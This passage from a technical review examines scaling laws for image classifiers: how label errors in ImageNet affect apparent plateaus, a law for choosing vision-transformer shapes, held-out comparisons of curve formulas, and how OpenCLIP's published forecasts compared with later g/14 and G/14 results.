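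A ReaL error of 9% doesn't mean that these models misidentify 9% of images, since ReaL still contains mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), the source of the review of 676 apparent mistakes described earlier, used a subset of ImageNet with several acceptable labels per image, on which the best models were already more than 97% accurate. Nearly half of the apparent mistakes were not real ones, so the models' true error rate on this subset was below 2%. However, 40% of the apparent mistakes were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. The reviewers collected 68 of these into a separate test, ImageNet-Major, because a good model should get nearly all of them right.

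Volkov and colleagues' 2026 relabelling covers the whole validation set and allows a fuller estimate. Their new labels reject the original label on 4,150 images, and another 1,886 images contain no object from any ImageNet class. Leaving out the images with no valid class, 48,114 remain. The most accurate model they tested, EVA-02, made about 4,170 errors on these when judged by the original labels. Their accuracy figures for each group of images make it possible to divide those errors into three roughly equal parts:

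- In about 1,400 cases the new labels reject the original label and accept EVA-02's answer, so the fault is in the original label.
- In about 1,390 cases the old and new labels agree, and EVA-02's answer was wrong by both.
- The other 1,380 or so are less clear. They include images with several objects where EVA-02 named a different one from the original label, and images where its answer matched neither the old label nor the new ones.

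Faulty or incomplete labels therefore account for between one third and two thirds of EVA-02's remaining errors, which is consistent with Vasudevan and colleagues' figure of nearly half. On images where the two sets of labels agree, EVA-02's error was 3.2%.

A classifier that gave a correct answer, by the new labels, for all 48,114 images would still disagree with the original labels on at least the 4,150 disputed images, an error of at least 8.6%. EVA-02's error on the original labels was 8.7%, and the fitted floor for fine-tuned models in 2021 was 9%. These figures are close partly by coincidence, because EVA-02 made real mistakes on good images and made up for them by reproducing ImageNet's label on at least a third of the disputed images. The match therefore doesn't establish that the curve had found the level of label noise. Label noise doesn't set a hard floor either, because a model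 that learned more of ImageNet's labelling habits could have an error below 8.6%.

Volkov and colleagues' results suggest that models learn these habits, and that part of what counts as progress on ImageNet is skill at predicting what its labellers wrote. The new labels raised the scores of general-purpose models that take both images and text, such as GPT-5.4, by five to six points, but raised EVA-02's by only 0.05. On disputed images with a single type of object, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 was almost 19 points ahead on the original labels.

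These estimates depend on the new labels being right. Volkov and colleagues' seven annotators were not experts on the animal species that make up much of ImageNet, and they could see other models' suggestions while they worked, which may have biased some labels towards those models. The number of acceptable labels also depends on whether annotators record small or marginal objects. Volkov and colleagues found more than one class in 33% of images, while four earlier studies found between 11% and 22%.

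The tests that still show progress have label errors too. Volkov and colleagues checked images on which two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label, and estimated the minimum share of wrong labels at about 2% in ObjectNet, 4% in ImageNet-v2 and 6% in ImageNet-A. ViT-22B's error rates on these tests are still far higher, so there is room for further gains, but label noise will eventually flatten these curves as well.

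### Whether supervised labels ran out

Another explanation is that ImageNet error levelled off because of the training labels rather than the test. Once a network can separate JFT's categories as well as the noisy labels allow, a larger network may have nothing more to learn from them. If so, a training method other than supervised learning would lower the error further.

Larger models did not always perform better. The smaller G/14 matched ViT-22B on segmentation when it had enough labelled examples, and Dehghani and colleagues found several few-shot tasks on which accuracy did not rise with size. CoCa, a 2.1-billion-parameter model trained on captions as well as JFT labels, equalled ViT-22B on one video test and beat it by 2.5 points on the other with a tenth of the parameters. But CoCa had an advantage in this comparison because it used larger images and more detailed features of each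 frame.

Although ViT-22B stalled on ImageNet, its errors on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A kept falling, so it had probably not exhausted what a model could learn from JFT's labels. Distance estimates also improved more from ViT-e to ViT-22B than from ViT-L to ViT-e. JFT's labels contain no information about distance, so training on them was still producing more useful features at 22 billion parameters. The extra billion images and the changes to the architecture may have contributed, but they could equally have helped on ImageNet.

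Self-supervised models allow a more direct check because they learn from images without labels. If supervised labels caused the plateau, these models might be expected to exceed it. Volkov and colleagues tested one of the best known, Meta's DINOv3, which needs labels only for the classifier that turns its features into ImageNet classes. It scored 86.5% on the original labels and 87.7% on the new ones, while EVA-02 scored 91.3% and 91.4%. Removing labels from the main stage of training did not by itself produce a better score, even on the corrected labels.

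On the disputed images with a single type of object, DINOv3 was right 36% of the time, the same as the supervised models. Models that learn by matching images with text were right 43% to 44% of the time. DINOv3 learned its features from unlabelled images, so its low score probably comes from the ImageNet labels used to train its classifier. Low scores on disputed images therefore seem to come from training the classifier rather than from JFT or any other labels used earlier.

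Determining how self-supervised models scale would require more than one score. It would require a series of DINOv3-style models of different sizes, trained on the same images, with errors measured against both sets of labels. If their errors levelled off near the same values as supervised models' errors, there would be much stronger evidence that the test causes the plateau on ImageNet. For now, the evidence favours the test as the main cause, though the form of training may be a secondary one.

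### Predicting a model's shape

A scaling law can also forecast something other than error. *Getting ViT in Shape* used one to choose a network's dimensions for a given amount of compute. The dimensions are the depth (the number of layers), the width (how many numbers represent each patch) and the MLP size (the width of the hidden layer inside each block). For each dimension x and compute t, the researchers fitted

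E = αx^(−a) + (βx^b + ξ)t^(−c) + ε,

where E is the 10-shot error on ImageNet, ε is the floor and the other Greek and Latin letters are fitted constants. The first term is the error that remains because the dimension is too small, and it shrinks as x grows. The second term is the error due to limited training. It shrinks with compute but grows with x, because a larger network costs more per image and so sees fewer images on the same budget. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best compromise:

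x* = (αa t^c / βb)^(1/(a+b)),

so the best value of x grows as t to the power c/(a + b). The fitted exponents were about 0.22 for width, 0.45 for depth and 0.6 for MLP size. In practice the researchers divided each increase in compute among the three dimensions, and the recommended parameter count rose only about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

The procedure took 115 training runs. In one group of runs, the researchers started from a large shape and reduced one dimension at a time to estimate the exponents. Some of these networks had more than a billion parameters, so the law was based on large models as well as small ones. In the other group, they trained small networks on 600 million images and scaled up from the best one. The final model used roughly a thousand times as much compute as that network. To test the formula, the researchers left the full-size version of the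 large shape out of the fit, and the formula predicted its error accurately.

They then used the law to design a model, SoViT-400m/14, for g/14's compute budget. It has a width of 1,152, a depth of 27 and an MLP size of 4,304. They chose this shape before training the model but published the prediction and the result together.

| | SoViT-400m/14 | ViT-g/14 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 428 million | 1.0 billion | 1.8 billion |
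| ImageNet accuracy, fine-tuned | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| ReaL accuracy, fine-tuned | 91.0% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| GFLOPs per image at 518 pixels | 1,374 | 3,208 | 5,668 |

SoViT matched ViT-g/14's ImageNet accuracy with less than half the parameters and less than half the compute per image, and it came within about 0.1 points of the larger ViT-G/14. Training SoViT took at least as much compute as training ViT-g/14, because it processed 40 billion images instead of 16 billion.

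The benefit did not carry over to every task. SoViT was a point better than g/14 on ObjectNet with a linear classifier, but two points worse on GQA, a test of questions about images. In a segmentation task that also separates individual objects, it scored 43.7, barely above the smaller L/16 (43.5) and well below g/14 (44.8). The researchers concluded that such tasks might need a differently shaped model.

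These results test the law only loosely, because so many models reach nearly the same score on ImageNet. The researchers ran a better test at a smaller compute budget, that of a ViT-B/14 trained on 4 billion images. The optimised model, SoViT-150m/14, had a 10-shot accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 76.6% for ViT-B/14. A network the same size as SoViT-150m but with ViT-B's proportions scored between the two. Making any one dimension larger or smaller while holding compute fixed lowered accuracy, and changes in width lowered it most. At g/14's compute budget, where scores were close to the plateau, the optimised shape improved 10-shot accuracy by only 0.1 points, from 84.0% to 84.1%.

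The law also suggests that ViT-22B was far too large for its training compute, which was about 15 times SoViT's. Extending the 2.5-fold rule to that much compute gives a model of about 1.3 billion parameters that processes some 200 billion images, whereas ViT-22B had 22 billion parameters and processed 11.6 billion images. A smaller model trained on more images might have had a lower error on ImageNet and elsewhere. But 200 billion images would mean about 50 passes through a collection of 4 billion, and the shape law assumes an unlimited supply of new images. In the 2021 experiments, L/16's error had begun to rise by about 55 passes through the 300-million-image set, when it was 2.8 points higher than after equally long training on the full collection. The law's recommendation may therefore be unreliable at this scale.

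## Which curve shapes predicted held-out image-classification results

Researchers can use held-out tests to compare several formulas by fitting them to the same small runs and scoring their predictions against the same larger runs. The results for ViT-e and ViT-22B could not show whether another formula would have predicted them better.

### Small residual networks on part of ImageNet

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld et al. (2019) ran an early test of this kind with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 25.5 million parameters. They made successively narrower copies, each with a quarter of the parameters of the one before, down to about 6,000. They trained the copies on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images and on random subsets as small as 20,000 images.

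Their formula predicts error from the number of training images, n, and the number of parameters, m. It first computes

S = n^(−α) + b m^(−β) + c,

and then converts S into an error rate:

E = E_0 S / √(S² + η²).

E_0 is the error of random guessing, which is 99.9% on ImageNet. While S is much larger than the constant η, the error stays close to E_0. Once S is much smaller than η, the error is roughly E_0 S/η, the sum of a power law in data, a power law in model size, and a constant floor.

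The researchers fitted the five constants to networks with at most 1/16 of ResNet-50's parameters (about 1.6 million), trained on at most 1/8 of the images (about 160,000). They then predicted the error of larger networks trained on more images. The mean difference was 4.5% of the measured error, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. These give a root-mean-square difference of 6.5%, or about 1.6 points on an error rate of 25%. Every run made 90 passes through its data, so the full-size run took about 128 times the compute of the largest fitted one. Few later tests on images extrapolated this far, although the target network was small.

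The method failed when the fitted runs had barely improved on random guessing, as happened with small datasets of aircraft, textures and video frames. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept the learning rate and other settings the same at every size, so their curve describes results only under those settings. Better tuning of the large networks could have produced results that departed from the curve.

The formula's error floor poorly predicted what other systems could achieve. The constants that Rosenfeld and colleagues report for ImageNet (c = 3.63 and η = 18.5) imply a floor of about 19%, but vision transformers trained on much larger datasets later reached error rates below 10%. The formula had predicted error fairly well across a hundredfold increase in compute, though only for ResNets trained on ImageNet alone, and its floor applied only to those systems.

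### Why the closest fit can give a worse forecast

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared four formulas and argued that researchers should choose between them by extrapolation error. In the B/16 example above, an exponent of 0.24 best fitted the results up to 500 million training images, but 0.40 best predicted those from 1 to 2 billion. When curves fit the same data, a larger exponent goes with a higher floor, so the curve that predicted best flattened sooner than the closest fit, which was too optimistic.

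In the four formulas, x is the number of images a network has seen during training:

| Formula | Equation | Shape on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | E = βx^(−c) | Straight |
| Saturating power law | E = βx^(−c) + E_∞ | Flattens towards the floor E_∞ |
| Shifted power law | E = β(1/x + γ)^c | Flattens towards the floor βγ^c |
| S-shaped formula | (E − E_∞)/(E_0 − E)^α = βx^(−c) | Starts flat at random guessing, falls, then flattens towards E_∞ |

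The S-shaped formula was their own proposal. A network that has seen very little data does hardly better than guessing, so its error falls slowly at first. None of the other three formulas can represent this slow start, and including it in the fit distorts their exponents and floors. The constant α controls how long the slow start lasts, and at α = 0 the S-shaped formula is the same as the saturating power law.

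The researchers first tried the formulas on an artificial problem whose lowest possible error was known. They trained a linear classifier on points with 100 coordinates and flipped 20% of the labels at random, so no classifier could have an error below 20%. The saturating power law predicted the error accurately only after they discarded the results from small training sets. The S-shaped formula was accurate with or without those results.

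They then built a benchmark of 72 image-classification tasks and 20 language tasks. For the image tasks, they trained six networks with 32 million to 494 million parameters on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images. The networks were two sizes each of BiT, the vision transformer and the MLP mixer, a design that uses neither convolution nor attention. After fitting a classifier to 5, 10 or 25 labelled images per class, they measured error on ImageNet, CIFAR-100, a set of bird photographs and Caltech101, a set of objects in 101 classes. The S-shaped formula predicted best on more than 70% of the image tasks.

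Each task used the lower half of the range of x for fitting and the upper half for scoring, so the extrapolation distance was at most 2. The "larger system" was the same network after more training. These tasks therefore show how well a formula predicts the benefit of more data, but not how well it predicts a larger network's performance.

### Power laws with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula, which they adapted from astrophysics. It joins several power laws end to end:

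y = a + b x^(−c_0) × ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i f_i).

Here y is the error, a is the floor, and ∏ multiplies together one factor for each break, numbered i = 1 to n. With no breaks, the formula is a saturating power law. When x is far below d_i, the term (x/d_i)^(1/f_i) is nearly zero, so the factor is close to 1. When x is far above d_i, the factor is close to (x/d_i)^(−c_i). On log-log axes, the slope of the error above the floor therefore changes from −c_0 to −(c_0 + c_1) around x = d_1. A smaller f_i makes the change at break i sharper.

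For example, if c_0 = 0.1 and c_1 = 0.2, a tenfold increase in x removes 21% of the error above the floor before the break and 50% after it. If c_1 is −0.15 instead, the slope after the break is +0.05 and the error rises. The formula can therefore describe networks that get worse before they improve again, which the four older formulas cannot do.

On the 72 image tasks, the broken power law extrapolated best on 50, or 69.44%. The S-shaped formula was best on 10, the shifted power law on 7, the saturating power law on 3 and the plain power law on 2. (On the language tasks, the broken power law was best on 75%.) Caballero and colleagues measured error as the root mean square of the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured error rates. Multiplied by 100, small values are close to percentages of the measured error. For 10-shot error on ImageNet, they are:

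| Network | Power law | Saturating | Shifted | S-shaped | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 494 million parameters | 12.7 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| BiT, 61 million | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| MLP mixer, 226 million | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MLP mixer, 73 million | 9.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Vision transformer, 110 million | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Vision transformer, 32 million | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
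| Average | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

These differences are large compared with the improvement the formulas had to predict. With an exponent of 0.24, doubling the number of images lowers the error by about 15%. The power law missed by 4.6% for the 110-million-parameter vision transformer, which is nearly a third of that reduction. The broken power law missed by 0.6%, or about a twenty-fifth of it.

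The saturating power law did no better than the plain one in any row, and their prediction errors are identical on 17 of the benchmark's 18 ImageNet tasks, probably because the fitted floor was zero. If the fitted results include a slow start, the steepening it causes on a log-log plot can hide the flattening near a floor. Adding a floor was therefore not enough to improve the forecasts on these tasks. The formula also had to allow for the slow start, or the researchers had to leave out the earliest results.

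The broken power law was less successful on Caltech101, where it was the sole best formula on only 8 of 18 tasks. On five of the six tasks with MLP mixers, its errors were between 15 and 21, while the plain power law's were between 8 and 14. The broken power law may have fitted a bend to noise, which can easily happen with a formula that has six constants (the number for one break).

Caballero and colleagues also tested the 2021 formula for vision transformers, which has both a floor and a constant for the slow start, on points taken from Zhai and colleagues' plot of the compute frontier. They fitted this formula and the broken power law to the runs with less compute, then predicted the runs with more. The 2021 formula missed by 1.5% for 10-shot error and 0.57% for fine-tuned error, compared with 0.9% and 0.54% for the broken power law. The uncertainties are at least about as large as these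 differences, so the test doesn't clearly favour either formula. The 2021 formula did well, since a 1.5% miss on an error rate of 15% is only about 0.2 points. The paper that introduced the formula did not report this test.

### Model size, data and training steps together

All the formulas since Rosenfeld and colleagues' describe one quantity at a time. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, returned to the problem of predicting error when several quantities change at once. Their building block is a broken power law in several variables. For two quantities and one break, it is

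K = b x_1^(−c_1) x_2^(−c_2) × (1 + (x_1^(g_1) x_2^(g_2)/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f).

The break now occurs wherever x_1^(g_1) x_2^(g_2) equals d, so its position in one quantity depends on the other. For instance, a larger model can reach the break after a different number of training steps than a smaller one. The full formula adds terms for the limits that each quantity imposes by itself, for a floor on the error, and for an upper limit such as the error of random guessing. It also has a term for overfitting, which can make the error rise when a network trains too long on too few images.

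The researchers tested the unified formula on 23 image tasks. All of them varied the dataset size and the number of training steps, and two also varied the number of parameters, using Zhai and colleagues' results for vision transformers with 16-pixel patches. The researchers compared the formula with one that Muennighoff and colleagues devised in 2023 for language models that train repeatedly on limited text, and with three simpler versions of itself. A1 is the building block alone, A2 adds a floor and the separate limits, and A3 adds upper limits and a term for badly chosen training settings but has no term for overfitting. The errors below are on the same scale as before, and the last three rows average the published figures over seven networks.

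| Test | Quantities varied | Repeated-data formula | A1 | A2 | A3 | Unified formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Parameters, data, steps | 25.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Birds | Parameters, data, steps | 26.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet | Data, steps | 31.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Birds | Data, steps | 40.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Cars | Data, steps | 61.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

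The unified formula was best on 14 of the 23 tasks, and A3 was best on 5. The unified formula's large lead over the repeated-data formula shows little, because the repeated-data formula assumes that extra passes through the data eventually stop helping but never hurt. It therefore cannot produce a rise in error like the one L/16 showed on 30 million images.

The comparison with A1, A2 and A3 is more informative. Caballero and colleagues prove that, with enough breaks, all four versions can approximate the same set of curves, so the unified formula's advantage must come from a structure that makes some shapes easier to fit than others. Its advantage over A3 is small, and the comparison is between the formula and parts of itself. The test on Zhai and colleagues' data also left out g/14 and G/14, the models with 14-pixel patches, on which the 2021 frontier flattened most.

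### Bends beyond the fitted range

The main objection to broken power laws is that they cannot locate a bend that lies beyond the data used to fit them. With enough breaks, the formula can follow any smooth curve, so a close fit to past results is no evidence about the next bend. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in flat stretches, which may mean that a network's error is near its floor or about to drop sharply.

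Caballero and colleagues tested this limit in the 2022 paper. They trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, a task on which error starts to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. The broken power law predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. To check whether noise was the cause, the researchers generated noise-free points from the fitted curve, as if they had averaged an unlimited number of runs. They still needed points from at least 415 examples, almost exactly where the break was, so more precise measurements of smaller runs would not have revealed it.

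They partly concede the objection. They write that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data, a limit that also applies to simpler formulas. They also argue that real curves usually need few breaks. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the largest of the fitted runs and keeping the version that best predicts them. This guards against fitting noise, but it cannot detect a bend that none of the runs has reached. The 2026 paper states the same limit for several quantities at once, saying that the fitted runs must come close to each break.

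A bend inside the data can also be ambiguous, because the formula can fit a flattening curve either by raising the floor or by adding a break followed by a shallower slope. Between g/14 and G/14, Zhai and colleagues' largest models, 10-shot error fell with an exponent of only 0.05. If that slope continued, ten times G/14's compute would lower its error from 15.1% to 13.5%. With the 2021 floor of 12% and exponent of 0.32, the prediction is also 13.5%, so a held-out test at that scale could not distinguish the two explanations. At a thousand times G/14's compute, however, the shallow slope gives 10.7% and the floor gives 12.3%.

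### A doubling compared with a new generation

Most of the evidence for the S-shaped and broken formulas comes from predicting how the same network would perform if trained on at most twice as many images. The step to a new model is usually much larger. ViT-22B, for example, used about 6.7 times G/14's compute and had 12 times as many parameters.

Some tests go further. The 2022 paper shows the broken power law predicting the ImageNet error of MLP mixers at more than ten times the largest number of images in the fit, and reports a language-model example at over 100,000 times. These individual successes don't show how often the formula would fail at such distances. The 2026 paper's example of tenfold extrapolation in several quantities at once comes from a small network on an artificial task. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot's camera will see, used one-break versions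 of both formulas as baselines. Its researchers fitted curves to results from models of up to 2 billion parameters and tested the predictions at 4 and 8 billion, only two and four times larger.

A formula's ranking in short extrapolations may not hold in long ones, as the earlier attempt to predict G/14 from smaller runs showed. Lourie and colleagues warn of a related problem with using fitted curves to choose between models. When the curves are extrapolated far enough, the comparison depends almost entirely on the estimated floors, so the model with the lowest predicted loss may be the one whose floor the fit underestimated most.

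## OpenCLIP's forecasts and the image-text models that followed

Researchers on the OpenCLIP project went beyond a held-out test by publishing forecasts for models larger than any they had finished training. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 to match images with text.

CLIP contains two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. The networks learn from pairs of images and captions from the web through contrastive training. Each training step compares every image in a batch with every caption, then adjusts both networks so that the lists for true pairs become more similar and those for mismatched pairs less similar. The trained model can classify images without labelled examples. A researcher writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model assigns each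 image to the class whose description matches it best. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly this way.

### A straight line through 29 training runs

In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained OpenCLIP models with five sizes of vision transformer, from B/32 to g/14, generally pairing larger image networks with larger text networks. The training sets contained 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a public collection. Each run processed about 3, 13 or 34 billion samples, counting repeats of the same pair. They trained the three smaller models on every combination of dataset and run length. H/14 and g/14 needed too much compute for that, so they trained each once on the largest set, H/14 for 34 billion samples and g/14 for 13 billion. The 29 runs took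 more than a million GPU-hours.

To fit the curve, the researchers divided the compute scale into bins, kept the best model in each bin and drew a straight line through the results on log-log axes. The conference version by Cherti and colleagues gives the formula for zero-shot error on ImageNet as

E = 5.86 C^(−0.11),

where E is a fraction and C is compute in billions of multiply-accumulate operations. Ten times as much compute removes 22% of the error, and halving the error takes more than 500 times as much. The formula has no floor.

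The results gave little reason to add an error floor. Four of the models were each trained on the largest dataset for 34 billion samples, so they differ mainly in size. Their published accuracies imply an exponent of 0.12 between B/32 and B/16, 0.13 between B/16 and L/14, and 0.15 between L/14 and H/14, so error was falling slightly faster at the top of the range than at the bottom. Cherti and colleagues nevertheless warned that other studies had found saturation at both ends of the scale, and said they could extrapolate only to scales close to those they had measured.

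### What g/14 and G/14 achieved

The largest run in the fit was H/14's, which reached 78.0% accuracy. The researchers forecast the accuracy of g/14 after a full 34 billion samples, and of G/14, which has 1.8 billion parameters in its image network and 0.7 billion in its text network. They also forecast retrieval on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, where the model ranks the images for each caption and succeeds if the right one is among the first five.

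The g/14 result appears in a reply to user AlexWortega's question on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) reports the G/14 results.

| Model and test | Forecast | Result | Forecast gain over H/14 | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g/14, ImageNet | 79.1% | 78.5% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| G/14, ImageNet, after the main run | 80.5% | 79.1% | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
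| G/14, ImageNet, after further tuning | 80.5% | 79.4% | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| G/14, ImageNet, average of three checkpoints | 80.5% | 80.1% | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| G/14, COCO retrieval | 75.7% | 74.9% | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |

All the forecasts were too high. The predicted accuracies were close to the measured ones, missing by at most 1.4 points, but the forecasts extrapolated only a short way. They assumed 1.5 times H/14's compute for g/14 and 2.8 times for G/14.

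The g/14 run is the cleaner test because it used the same data and number of samples as H/14, and a similar batch size (about 88,000 pairs instead of 79,000). It achieved about half the predicted gain, which corresponds to an exponent of only 0.06 between H/14 and g/14. The shortfall could be the start of a plateau or partly chance. It was 0.6 points, and when Cherti and colleagues trained B/32 twice with identical settings, the two accuracies differed by 0.4 points, so a single run isn't enough to tell.

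G/14 had a larger predicted gain, but the researchers changed the recipe to make the run affordable. They discarded a random half of each image's patches during the main run, doubled the batch size to 160,000 pairs and doubled the learning rate. Together, these changes made training unstable early on, so the researchers adjusted other settings to compensate. After 32 billion samples, the model's accuracy was 79.07%.

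They then tuned the model on whole images, since it had been trained only on half of each image. Three runs with different settings gave 79.43%, 79.45% and 79.2%, and averaging the weights of the three networks gave 80.1%. H/14 had no such averaging, so comparing it with the 80.1% model credits the scaling law with an improvement that came from averaging. The individual tuned models, at about 79.4%, are a fairer comparison, and they achieved a little under 60% of the predicted gain.

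Discarding patches also reduced the compute, which makes the forecast harder to judge. Cherti and colleagues assumed that G/14 would process every patch, at 533 billion multiply-accumulate operations per sample. With half the patches gone, the figure is roughly 290 billion, judging by the sizes of the two networks. The main run therefore used about 1.5 times as much compute as H/14's run, not 2.8 times. For that much compute, the fitted line gives an accuracy of about 79%, almost exactly what the main run reached. So the forecast for G/14 was too high, but the line relating error to compute may have been right. This calculation assumes that an operation on half an image improves accuracy as much as one on a whole image, which is uncertain.

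It is also slightly unclear whether the G/14 forecast appeared before the model's training began. Wortsman, a co-author of the 2022 paper, announced the model on 24 January 2023, but the announcement does not include a start date. At the reported training speeds, the main run needed about two weeks of computing, so it could have started after the forecast appeared.

### Where G/14 improved most

G/14's gain on ImageNet was modest, but on some related tests it was much larger. Wortsman's post gives these accuracies:

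| Test | H/14 | G/14 | Share of H/14's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 80.1% | 10% |
| ImageNet-v2 | 70.8% | 73.6% | 10% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 66.6% | 68.9% | 7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.7% | 73.0% | 11% |
| ImageNet-A | 59.2% | 69.3% | 25% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.3% | 92.1% | 26% |

The gain of ten points on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that fooled earlier classifiers, stands out. Extending the trend from B/32 through H/14 to G/14's nominal compute gives an accuracy of about 66% on this test, three points below the actual result. The same method gives 80.7% on ImageNet, slightly above the actual result. Cherti and colleagues had also fitted a curve to the average error on the five tests other than ImageNet, with an exponent of 0.13. From H/14's result, that exponent implies an average accuracy of 74.7% for G/14, which reached 75.4%. G/14 therefore did slightly better than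 expected on these five tests on average, despite its disappointing ImageNet result.

Wrong labels can explain only part of the slow progress on ImageNet, because these models were still well short of the accuracy that the labels allow. OpenCLIP's H/14 scored 88.5% after fine-tuning on ImageNet, ten points above its zero-shot accuracy. Much of the zero-shot error must therefore come from matching images to written class descriptions, which further training on labelled examples can improve.

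G/14 did worse on some tests, scoring 71.6% on handwritten digits, down from 72.9%, and losing 0.7 points on a collection of scenes. A model's score on a single unusual test can rise or fall a lot, so a smooth curve for ImageNet predicts such scores poorly.

### The forecasts for 68 billion samples

Cherti and colleagues also forecast what would happen if training continued for 68 billion samples:

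| Model | Forecast ImageNet accuracy | Forecast COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| H/14 | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| g/14 | 80.7% | 75.9% |
| G/14 | 81.9% | 77.0% |

Nobody appears to have published a test of these forecasts. The run closest in length is in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), for which Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an H/14 model for 100 billion samples. It reached 75.1% on ImageNet, well below the forecast of 79.7% for a shorter run. But they used unfiltered web data in many languages, a different training loss and images with half their patches removed, so their result is weak evidence for or against the LAION forecast.

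An exact test of OpenCLIP's forecasts may no longer be possible, because LAION's English collection consists of links to images on the web, some of which no longer work. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, a 2025 study by Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, used an updated release of the collection in which about 30% of the links were dead, leaving 1.4 billion pairs.

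Repeated data also gives reason to expect that the forecasts were too high. A run of 68 billion samples passes through 2.3 billion pairs about 29 times, and the formula treats the last pass as equal to a first pass through new data. Cherti and colleagues' results show that later passes are less useful. When they lengthened L/14's training from 13 to 34 billion samples, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the largest dataset but only 0.9 points on each of the smaller ones, where the model had seen every pair many more times.

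Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, built this effect into a scaling law. They started from the usual formula for the error after n samples,

y = a n^b + d,

where b is negative and d is the floor. The slope of its falling part is ab n^(b−1), so the benefit of one more sample depends on b. They then let b shrink each time the model sees the same data again. After k repeats it becomes

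b × (1/2)^(k/τ),

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. If b starts at −0.12 and τ is 10, then b is −0.06 after ten repeats and −0.03 after twenty. Further training still helps under this formula, but by less and less.

Goyal and colleagues showed that a short experiment can lead researchers to choose the wrong dataset for a long training run. From a pool of 128 million image-text pairs, they kept the 10% whose captions best matched the images, following LAION's method, and trained B/32 models on either the filtered set or the whole pool. After 128 million samples, training on the filtered set gave scores 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tests. That lead then shrank, and after about 450 million samples the whole pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair more than 30 times.

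This crossing point may not apply to larger datasets. Contrastive training compares each image with many captions, so doubling a dataset quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues therefore expect data in a large pool to lose value more slowly as it is repeated. The 29 passes in Cherti and colleagues' forecast might reduce the data's value less than 29 passes through a small dataset would, but the original formula does not account for any such loss.

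### Different data, different exponents

The exponent of 0.11 describes models trained on LAION. Cherti and colleagues also fitted OpenAI's CLIP models, which have the same architectures but learned from a private collection of 400 million pairs. On ImageNet the OpenAI models improved faster with compute. On retrieval the order was reversed:

| Test | Exponent, LAION | Exponent, OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|
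| ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Average of five related tests | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| COCO retrieval | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Flickr30K retrieval | 0.19 | 0.10 |

With an exponent of 0.16, ten times the compute removes 31% of the ImageNet error, compared with 22% at 0.11. The gap is easy to miss in small models. After training on 13 billion samples, B/32 scored 63.4% with OpenAI's data and 63.2% with LAION's 400 million pairs, which on its own would suggest that the two datasets were equally good. The larger L/14 scored 75.5% with OpenAI's data and 73.1% with LAION's.

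The exponents for OpenAI's data come from only three models, all trained for the same number of samples, whereas the LAION fit mixes runs of different lengths. This difference explains only a little of the gap. Calculating the LAION exponent the same way, from B/32 and L/14 after 13 billion samples on 400 million pairs, raises it to 0.13, still below the 0.16 for OpenAI's data. Batch size doesn't explain the gap either, since changing it moved accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

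Cherti and colleagues suspected that the split between ImageNet and retrieval results came from how each collection was put together. OpenAI may have gathered images that resemble ImageNet's. LAION's creators kept pairs that an early CLIP model scored as good matches, which may favour retrieval. Nezhurina and colleagues later found the same split, using many more small runs and no more than three passes through the data. They also trained on two newer collections, DataComp and the more heavily filtered DFN. DataComp gave better ImageNet results than LAION and about equal retrieval. DFN beat both on both tasks, but they tested it only up to 300 million samples.

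A forecast from this kind of curve therefore applies to only one test and one training dataset. A forecast that applied the ImageNet exponent measured on LAION to a model trained on OpenAI's collection would have underestimated the model's classification performance and overestimated its retrieval performance.

### CLIP compared with MaMMUT

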